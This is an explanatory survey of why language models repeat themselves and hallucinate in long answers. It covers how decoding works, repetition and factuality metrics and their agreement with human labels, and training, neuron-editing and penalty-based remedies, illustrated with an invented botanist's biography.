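# Repetition and hallucination in long texts written by language models, and what reduces them

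## How a model writes a long answer, and how its repetitions and errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and chatbots, search assistants and writing tools then use it to produce answers, some of them thousands of words long. Two failures recur in long answers. Sometimes the model repeats a phrase or sentence without adding anything, and in the worst case it never stops repeating it. More often it hallucinates, which means it writes fluent statements that are false or that the given sources do not support. Researchers disagree about what causes both failures and how much the proposed remedies achieve. Much of this disagreement depends on how models produce text and what the published error figures count.

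### One token at a time

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In next-token prediction, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule, the decoding method, uses those probabilities to pick one token. The program appends that token to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

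Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains the ones whose tokens have the highest combined probability, so it can accept a less likely word that leads to a more likely sentence. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems first exclude the least probable tokens, as in nucleus sampling.

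Most systems that sample also have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Whatever rule is used to choose tokens, each chosen token becomes input for every later prediction. In one-pass generation, the model writes the answer from start to end with no outline, check, revision or new source, so it never changes earlier tokens. A wrong date in the second sentence is therefore part of the input for predicting the third, just as two copies of a sentence are part of the input for predicting whether it will appear again.

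### Both failures in one short biography

Suppose a user wants a short life of Ilse Brandvik, an invented botanist, and supplies an encyclopedia entry: "Ilse Brandvik (1911–1987), Norwegian botanist, published a field guide to alpine mosses in 1952." The model writes:

> Ilse Brandvik was a Norwegian botanist, born in 1911. She published a field guide in 1949. Before the war she taught at a school in Bergen. She wrote about alpine mosses. She wrote about alpine mosses. She wrote about alpine mosses.

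The ending is repetitive but contains no factual error. The year 1949 is false, since the entry gives 1952. The entry neither mentions the school in Bergen nor rules it out, so that detail is unsupported. It could still be true, and a school archive might confirm it. In a summary of the entry, an unsupported detail is already a fault. For an open question with no source attached, someone first has to decide which sources to check the answer against.

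### Counting repetition

The usual unit for counting repetition is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. A program slides a window of that length along the text and counts how often each run occurs. Very short runs are a poor measure of repetition because good prose constantly repeats phrases like "in the" and "one of the". *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024), a study of models trained to write texts of about 5,000 tokens, therefore counted runs of five and ten tokens and flagged a text when the same run occurred at least three times.

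The measured share of repetitive texts depends heavily on whether repeated 5-grams or 10-grams are counted. Of 5,000 texts from one of the models Pham and colleagues trained, 24% contained a repeated 5-gram and only 3% a repeated 10-gram. The share also depends on length, since a shorter text has fewer chances to repeat itself. Mistral-Instruct had the fewest texts with repeated 5-grams, 12%, but it also wrote the shortest texts, at around 1,100 tokens. To find out whether repetition sets in late, Pham and colleagues compared the rate of repeated 5-grams before and after the 2,048th token, and they saw no collapse into repetition after that point in their trained models' texts.

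A simpler measure divides the number of different tokens by the total number of tokens in the text. If we treat each word as a token, the Brandvik answer has 25 different words out of 41, a ratio of 0.61. Without the two extra sentences, it would have 25 out of 31, or 0.81. The ratio needs no threshold, but it falls as any text gets longer because common words recur, so it gives a fair comparison only between texts of similar length.

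A repetition loop, in which the model writes the same words again and again and does not leave by itself, calls for a stricter test. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. By that test, all the open reasoning models they ran on competition mathematics looped at low temperature, and they looped less as the temperature rose. (Reasoning models write out long working before they answer.)

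The Brandvik text contains a 5-gram three times, so the looser *Suri* test flags it. It is far from counting as a loop, because its five-word sentence would have to appear 25 times in a row before any 30-word run occurred 20 times. This strict threshold suits mathematics, where legitimate working restates equations and conditions, and a looser one would raise false alarms. However, the strict test also misses paraphrased repetition. In one case that Pipis and colleagues describe, a small model first derived the same fact over and over and only later began repeating one statement verbatim, which is the stage an exact-match test is built to catch.

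### Scoring facts: split, search, judge, compute

Errors are harder to count than repeats because the text alone doesn't show whether a claim is true. The standard procedure is to split an answer into small claims, find evidence for each, judge whether the evidence supports it, and combine the judgments into a score.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short statement with one piece of information. A whole sentence is too coarse: an average sentence from the ChatGPT of that time held 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Factual precision is then a simple fraction:

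precision = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the prompts it answered. The definition gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the source does not contradict itself and that people would agree on whether it supports a fact. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet those conditions.

The Brandvik answer splits into eight facts: she was a botanist, was Norwegian, was born in 1911, published a field guide, did so in 1949, taught at a school in Bergen, taught there before the war, and wrote about alpine mosses. The entry supports five of them, so precision is 62.5%. A splitter that mistakenly counted the last sentence three times would find seven supported facts out of ten, raising precision to 70%. Repeating true sentences can therefore improve a factuality score, which is one reason to measure repetition and hallucination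 separately.

Min and colleagues first had people score biographies of 183 individuals. When two annotators labelled the same material, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model had written it. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts and cost $4 to label by hand, so the team also built an automatic estimator that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to classify each fact as true or false.

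For each of the three systems, some version of the estimator came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. The version that was off by 1.4 points on InstructGPT and 0.4 on ChatGPT was off by 9.9 on PerplexityAI. The total can also be close when many individual verdicts are wrong, because facts wrongly accepted offset facts wrongly rejected. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than a small Llama-based judge, yet the small judge often estimated the total better because it made errors in both directions.

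SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, discards facts irrelevant to the question, runs up to five searches for each remaining fact and then judges whether the results support it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed SAFE without parallel processing in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, and found that checking one answer took nearly 29 minutes and cost $0.49.

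Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both earlier scorers check everything, including opinions and figures of speech. SAFE had also split one remark about a museum into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best of these, and that it is one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. The extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours to resolve pronouns. The claim itself then serves as the search query, and a judge reads up to ten results.

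Precision alone rewards saying little, so VeriScore adopts a measure from SAFE that includes recall. With S supported claims among N, and K as the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage:

P = S / N,  R = min(S / K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

For biographies, Song and colleagues set K at 26. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 then has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.73 and a score of 0.83. An answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of only 0.80, but its recall is 1, so it scores higher, at 0.89, despite having ten unsupported claims rather than one. Readers may want that ranking for encyclopedia articles, but surely not for medical advice.

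Recall in this sense also depends on which models are tested, because K is the median number of claims in all their answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the judge, but sets K to the median number of *supported* claims. Two scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

Search results seldom contradict the claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported. Annotators working for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, which supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore would count both the contradicted and the undecided claims as unsupported, though only 9 of those 144 had evidence against them. One undecided claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Search snippets do not settle claims like this, but that does not show that a model made them up.

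Evaluators published in 2026 still check claims, but they no longer treat every claim the same way. EAVer (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a single trained model that runs the whole check. It groups claims about the same person or event, searches for evidence only for groups where its confidence is low, and writes a short memo of what it finds so that the evidence can be reused for related claims.

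*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole sentences. It draws a graph of the entities in each sentence, connecting any two that the sentence links in a checkable way. If the graph is compact and connected, the judge checks the sentence as it stands. If the graph has separate parts or a long chain of links (more than three steps across), the judge checks the links one by one, then rewrites the doubtful ones as claims and searches again.

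### How well the scorers agree with people

Zhao and colleagues compared automatic verdicts on 786 atomic facts from biographies with the majority vote of three annotators. FActScore agreed with the annotators on 70% of the facts and SAFE on 84%. Their own scorer, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and searches Google only for facts the page does not support, reached 89%. FActScore's figure is low partly because it checks only one Wikipedia page, while the annotators could use the whole internet. For example, the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, although that information is on the film's own page.

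Raw agreement overstates how well a scorer works when most claims are true. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right about 79% of sentences after one round of search. It recognised 95% of the supported sentences but only 16% of the unsupported ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. A second search for doubtful parts raised detection of unsupported sentences to 52%, but the judge then recognised fewer of the supported ones.

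Zheng and colleagues report this weakness directly, as the share of unsupported claims that a scorer passes as supported. The table gives their results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labelled claims. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, even when one group is larger. VeriFastScore is a 2025 successor to VeriScore that searches by sentence and judges claims in batches.

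| Scorer | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

The search counts are averages over this set and a second one. EAVer's developers made the comparison and ran the older pipelines with GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 beat those pipelines on macro-F1 without any search, so part of the gap probably comes from the judge model rather than the procedure. Even the best scorer in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If 10% of a model's claims lack support, and a scorer accepts 36% of those but never rejects a supported claim, it will report that 6.4% lack support.

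ElementCheck's gain is narrower than its overall average suggests. On 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, the two separated supported from unsupported sentences about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck was better at classifying sentences as supported, refuted or undecided, at 57.1% against 51.8%, but both scorers still distinguish refuted from undecided sentences poorly.

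Splitting an answer into claims now seems to cause less error than judging those claims, at least according to hand checks. Two of the researchers behind *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) read 410 extracted claims. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense out of context, and three that should have been extracted were missing. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, found splitting faults in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

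However, these checks mainly test whether each claim is faithful to the answer, so a trivial claim such as "Longwood House is a place" passes and still inflates the score. Agreement between automatic checks of splitting can also be hard to measure. In *TriQua* (2026), two judge models each found that over 99% of the claims extracted from biographies followed from the text, yet their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.26 and 0.48, because that statistic can fall sharply when nearly every label is the same.

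Better splitting cannot make up for bad evidence. In the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the remaining limits are search and judging, especially for claims whose truth changes over time.

Human labels can also be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summary sentences that people had marked as faithful to their source. Five automatic judges all found at least one unsupported part in 13.9% of these sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A manual review of ten of the flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed the judges' finding in four cases from the first and five from the second. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that people may mark a mostly correct sentence as faithful even when it contains a wrong number.

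### Errors, error rates and flawless answers

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others. An answer with 50 claims then contains one error on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. About 37% of such answers contain exactly one error, and 26% contain two or more. The chance of an error-free answer is 82% with 10 claims and below 2% with 200. For 95% of the 50-claim answers to be error-free, the error rate would have to fall from one claim in 50 to about one in 1,000.

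The number of errors and the chance of a flawless text can change even when the error rate stays the same. In the automatic scoring by Min and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a precision of about 40%. Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46, so a Vicuna biography contained roughly 27 unsupported facts instead of 10, along with more than twice as many supported ones. A method that only shortens answers will reduce the number of errors and raise the share of flawless texts, even if the model is no more reliable per claim.

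Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because the same error rate can leave very different shares of answers flawless. For 50-claim answers, a 2% error rate could mean that every answer contains exactly one error, or that 2% of answers are wrong throughout and the other 98% are flawless. The rate also changes as a text grows, since Zhao and colleagues measured lower precision in longer answers.

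Developers' own figures mix error rates per claim with error rates per answer, which makes them easy to misread. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access graded the factual accuracy of answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People who checked the claims extracted from these answers agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it tended to side with the grader. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of claims by the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking contained errors, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor o3. gpt-5-thinking made at least one major error in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 22.0% for o3.

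Neither measure can be calculated from the other, because only the claim rate includes minor errors. An o3 answer contained about nine claims on average. If its errors were independent, roughly 70% of its answers would have contained at least one error, major or minor, but the chart does not show that figure. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, when it could browse, had an error rate below 1% in five subject areas, including law and finance. If the rate were exactly 1% and errors were independent, about 40% of 50-claim answers would contain at least one error.

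## The view that repetition comes from training and from how each word is chosen

On this view, a model can fall into a repetition loop even on a subject that its training covered well. It learns during training to copy from earlier text, and a decoding method that favours the most probable tokens does not interrupt the copying. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is the choice of tokens, the training objective or the training text, and each proposed cause has its own remedies.

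### The most probable text is repetitive

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues compared decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). With each method, the model wrote 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase of two or more tokens at least three times in a row.

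They also measured perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
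| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Greedy decoding and beam search both produced text with much lower perplexity than human writing, meaning that the model assigned it a much higher probability. Much of that text was repetitive, so a failure to find probable text does not explain the repetition. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly moves to less predictable words. They inferred that larger models with the same training objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

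Unrestricted sampling rarely loops, but it too often picks from the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. If this "unreliable tail" holds 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one token from it, and that token then becomes input for everything after it. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while unrestricted sampling wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

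### Nucleus sampling on five words

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, excludes the least likely tokens. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "She published a", the model's vocabulary has only five words, and p is 0.8.

| Next word | Probability | Running total | Probability after the cut |
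|---|---|---|---|
| guide | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| book | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| paper | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| map | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| spoon | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |

The total passes 0.8 at "paper", so the method draws from the top three words. It excludes the absurd "spoon" but also the reasonable "map".

The number of words nucleus sampling keeps changes with the context. After "She published a field", the word "guide" might have a probability of 0.90, and nucleus sampling would then keep only that word. Top-k sampling always keeps a fixed number of tokens, so with k set to 3 it would keep three words in both contexts, including two poor ones after "field".

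Nucleus sampling with p set to 0.95 brought GPT-2's repetition and perplexity close to those of human text. However, Ivgi and colleagues found in 2024 that random sampling can replace repetition with hallucination.

### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement effect. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from novels, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

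For each copy they calculated three numbers:

- the average probability of its tokens;
- the share of its tokens that were more probable than in the original sentence;
- the "winner rate", the share that were more probable than in the original and were also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

After a single repetition, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the original sentence, even in the random strings. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. All three numbers then rose with further copies until they levelled off.

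As sentences were repeated, their probability rose faster and further if it was high to begin with. This explains why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it writes high-probability sentences. Sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and can stop copying at any token.

However, the chance that the model leaves the loop shrinks as the copies accumulate. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a 90% chance of following the loop, the chance of one more full copy is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and ten more copies are almost impossible. Once each token's chance reaches 99.9%, the chance of ten more copies is 90%.

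Nucleus sampling can even make a repetition loop impossible to leave, because a token whose probability reaches the threshold p becomes the only candidate. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They tested eleven open models on sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked at every token through the last ten copies, while none were locked under unrestricted sampling.

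Loops can also persist when words are chosen without a cut-off that excludes unlikely ones. Chen and Wang had two models write lists, tables and other structured text at a temperature of 0.6 with no cut-off, and 53 and 40 of 360 outputs looped until they reached the length limit. With the developers' recommended settings, which include a cut-off, the counts were 59 and 54. At a temperature of 1 without a cut-off, they were 24 and 0. The low temperature therefore seems to have done more to sustain these loops than the cut-off did.

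### Training models not to repeat

Standard training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, also lowers the probability of tokens that should not come next. To reduce repetition, it treats every earlier token in the text as unwanted, except the correct next one. As *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) sets it out, the added loss is

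loss = −Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the unwanted tokens c.

An unwanted token adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5, but only 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. A sequence-level version has the model write a continuation, then penalises every token in it that belongs to a repeated n-gram.

Neither version accounts for whether a repetition serves a purpose. A biography of Ilse Brandvik has to use her name many times, but the sequence-level loss treats a recurring full name like any other repeated n-gram. Xu and colleagues raised this objection, pointing to names, set phrases and proverbs.

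Their own method, DITTO, aims only at repeated sentences. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until it fills the model's input, and trains the model to give each copy a lower probability than the copy before. For a given token, let Pₙ be its probability in copy n and λ a factor of at most one. The loss is

loss = −log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|).

If a token had a probability of 0.8 in the previous copy and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.4. The loss is zero if the probability falls to 0.4, and it is 0.51 if the probability stays at 0.8. Training alternates between these artificial texts and ordinary ones, so the model still learns to repeat names where ordinary writing does.

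Xu and colleagues compared the methods by having models continue Wikipedia articles using greedy decoding. In their results below, MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on real text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
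| Unlikelihood, token and sequence level | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human writing | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Sequence-level unlikelihood training removed far more repetition than DITTO, but its texts often had little to do with the opening they were meant to continue. Human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two. DITTO was also the only method in the table that made the model better at predicting real text.

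A model trained with DITTO still repeated 4-grams twenty times as often as people do. Its advantage over the standard model also depends on greedy decoding. With nucleus sampling, the standard model repeated only 1.4% of its 4-grams and the DITTO model 0.98%, and the human rate is between the two.

Two variants of this training worked poorly. When Xu and colleagues trained the model to make each copy *at most* half as probable as the last, it learned to give any repeated sentence a probability close to zero immediately, and its MAUVE score fell to 0.66. When they trained on repeated texts of only 150 tokens, self-reinforcement gradually returned in longer texts.

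### The training text as the cause

Only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, repeat the sentence before, so it is puzzling that a model trained on it learns to repeat sentences. They suggested that the model learns a shortcut of finding the same words earlier in the text and copying what followed them, but they did not investigate where the shortcut comes from.

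Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace repetition to the training text. Good writing constantly reuses words and phrases, even if it hardly ever repeats whole sentences in a row, and a model that learns from this reuse learns to copy. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often they repeat pairs of words, divided each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

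Sorted passages may differ in other ways too, so Li and colleagues then kept the text the same and used repetition dropout, which hides a random share of the repeated n-grams from the model's attention during training. The model therefore cannot use them to predict what follows. On Wikitext-103, hiding 60% of the repeated n-grams cut repeated 4-grams in greedy output from 32.64% to 2.14%, while hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens cut them only to 22.66%. This comparison is the best evidence for the data explanation, because it shows that repeated words in the training text contribute much more to repetition than other words do.

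Training the model not to copy also made it worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26. Predictions suffer most for words tied to a text's subject, such as a name the model has just read. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such words from an ordinary GPT-2, it gave the words much lower probabilities, whereas the probabilities of grammatical words and stock phrases hardly changed.

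Li and colleagues go further and argue that rival remedies work because they too penalise repetition in the training text. One such remedy merges "high-inflow" words, which many different words tend to lead to, with their neighbours. Merging all high-inflow pairs left 28.35% of 4-grams repeated. Merging only the repeated pairs, which make up 8.1% of the training words, had about the same effect, leaving 27.12%. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs left more repetition, at 37.56%.

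Their test of ScaleGrad, which adjusts training to favour words not yet in the text, is weaker support for the claim. The full method cut repeated 4-grams to 4.44%, and a version restricted to repeated words cut them to 6.94%. But a version restricted to an equal number of random earlier words cut them to 10.94%, achieving most of the full method's reduction. Penalising repetition in the data clearly helps, but it cannot be the only reason ScaleGrad works.

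The two teams also reported different results for DITTO. Xu and colleagues found that it halved repeated 4-grams, but when Li and colleagues reran it, repeated 4-grams fell only from 32.64% to 28.34%. The teams used different models and prompts, and their results don't show why the reductions differed.

The rest of the dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. Li and colleagues call self-reinforcement a by-product of learning from repetitive text. They may be right, but the two accounts are compatible, because learning from repetitive text explains where copying comes from and self-reinforcement describes how copying turns into a loop during writing.

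Findings on model size and later training fit the data explanation fairly well. Li and colleagues tested OPT models of different sizes and found that repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters. The gains then faded, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. This mostly supports Holtzman and colleagues' prediction that size alone would not be enough.

Llama 2 repeated 47.8% of its word pairs before further training and 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. When it was trained instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive, the figure rose to 54.1%. The two sets differ in much besides repetition, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that repetitive training data makes a model repeat itself.

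However, the training text does not fully determine how much a model repeats itself. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared existing models trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly picked the most probable next token while seeing only the last two. In Pythia-160m, 43% of the runs ended with a single token repeating forever, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo-125m, a model of similar size.

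Something other than corpus and size must explain that gap, perhaps the tokenizer or the training schedule. But two tokens is far less context than a model has in ordinary writing, and Vera Zúñiga notes that adding nine tokens changes the results greatly. Comparing finished models also cannot refute an experiment that changed the training itself.

### Repetition inside the network

Other researchers look for the parts of the network that do the copying. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with about two to three billion parameters. They measured the activity of every neuron, a small unit that contributes to the model's output, and compared its average over the 30 tokens before a repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A few neurons became much more active, and their activity kept rising as the repetition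 went on. These neurons were mainly in the middle layers and the last layer.

Switching these neurons off when a repetition began reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and do not explain the rest.

They also raised the neurons' activity in texts that had not been repeating. In a typical case, the model finished its current sentence and then began to copy text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than particular words. Raising the activity of random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

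No single set of neurons explains all loops, possibly because loops differ. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts. With greedy decoding, 82% of these openings led to repetition. They then gave the model each repeated passage twice with no other text, which made it produce the same loop by imitation.

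The model produced identical words through different processes. After natural openings, its confidence was high from the first copy, and many attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens) each contributed a little. When it was imitating, its confidence started low and jumped after the second copy. A few heads contributed most of the effect, and some others counteracted the loop.

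With nucleus sampling, imitated loops kept the same words even at a high p once the input held several copies, whereas natural loops more often changed their wording. Two attention heads were active in both conditions, but after natural openings they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies. A loop may therefore start through another mechanism and continue by imitation.

These differences were much smaller in a 70-million-parameter model, and Mahaut and Franzon tested no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) suggests more overlap, as it reports early-layer signals of repetition that several model families share. The findings are compatible if a shared early signal can feed different processes later in the network.

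In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) permanently edited four of Google's Gemma 4 models. In the smallest, reversing the sign of one neuron's output stopped every loop on the prompts used to find that neuron, while the 31-billion-parameter model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On prompts and random seeds not used to select the neurons, the edits reduced the number of outputs with loops from 46 to 12 out of 384 across the four models.

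When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on other loops, even ones from the same prompt, the top-ranked neurons were quite different, so the edits did not reveal a general circuit for looping.

### Penalties and the repetition that texts need

Most users cannot retrain or edit a model, so they change its token probabilities while it writes. The usual penalties lower a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears. The *repetition penalty*, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides a positive logit by a constant. *LZ Penalty* (2025) gives 1.2 as the standard value.

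Suppose the correct next token has a logit of 12 and has already appeared, while another token that has not appeared has a logit of 11. The correct token is then 2.7 times as probable as the other. A repetition penalty that divides its logit by 1.2 lowers it to 10, which makes the other token 2.7 times as probable instead. The calculation is the same whether a repeated token continues a loop, closes a bracket or completes a name.

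Repetition penalties damage code and structured data most, because their grammar requires repeating the same symbols. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, applied penalties of 1.1 to 1.5 to a code-writing model. The penalties switched the choice to the second-ranked token at 27,720 of the 48,919 positions where the top token had appeared before and the second had not.

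Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage in one of the Gemma 4 models at a penalty of 1.3. In 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, the model's code degenerated into invented syntax, which continued until the output reached the length limit. The stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code.

A frequency penalty can similarly harm a model's work in mathematics, where solutions have to reuse the same terms. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) reports accuracy on a set of 500 problems of 89.8% with a presence penalty and 43.8% with a frequency penalty.

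N-gram blocking is even stricter, since it forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. If a model splits "Ilse Brandvik" into four tokens, blocking repeated 3-grams lets the full name appear only once.

Weak penalties allow legitimate repetition but may not end a loop. A presence penalty stays the same however often a token repeats, while the probability of continuing a loop grows. Chen and Wang found that in ten of their eleven models, at least 77% of the repeated texts stayed in a loop under a presence penalty of 1.0. A frequency penalty that counted tokens across the whole text ended all the loops, but one that counted only the last 64 tokens, as a widely used program does by default, left most of the texts looping.

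A newer method, DRY, penalises repeated sequences rather than single tokens. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, argue that the older penalties stop loops only at strengths that also harm formatting and fluency. DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a run of tokens that has already occurred, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. The default settings lower a token's logit by 0.8 if it extends a match of two tokens and by 13.1 if it extends a match of seven. To protect formatting, DRY does not match across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks.

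That protection keeps the penalty small in loops made of short lines or data fields, because no match can grow long. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY, and all of them had at most seven tokens between such marks. They added a term that counts how often the same continuation has occurred, regardless of the marks in between. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 loops ran to the length limit with default settings, 150 with DRY and none with DRY plus the new term.

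These penalties again interfere with legitimate repetition. When a user asked for text to be repeated word for word, either version of DRY cut the models' success rate from above 90% to about 10%. DRY also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The counting term alone kept mathematical accuracy at the default level and let only one loop run to the limit. But in a stricter copying test of 160 attempts per model, two models succeeded 76 and 62 times with the counting term, compared with 126 and 120 times without any penalty.

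### Where loops still occur

Several models trained to follow instructions now rarely loop, as Pipis and colleagues note, although severe looping has returned with reasoning models. In ordinary writing, the risk depends heavily on the form of the text. With the developers' recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's responses to requests for prose and in 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. When they asked for tables, lists, logs and similar formats, the rates were 21% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B.

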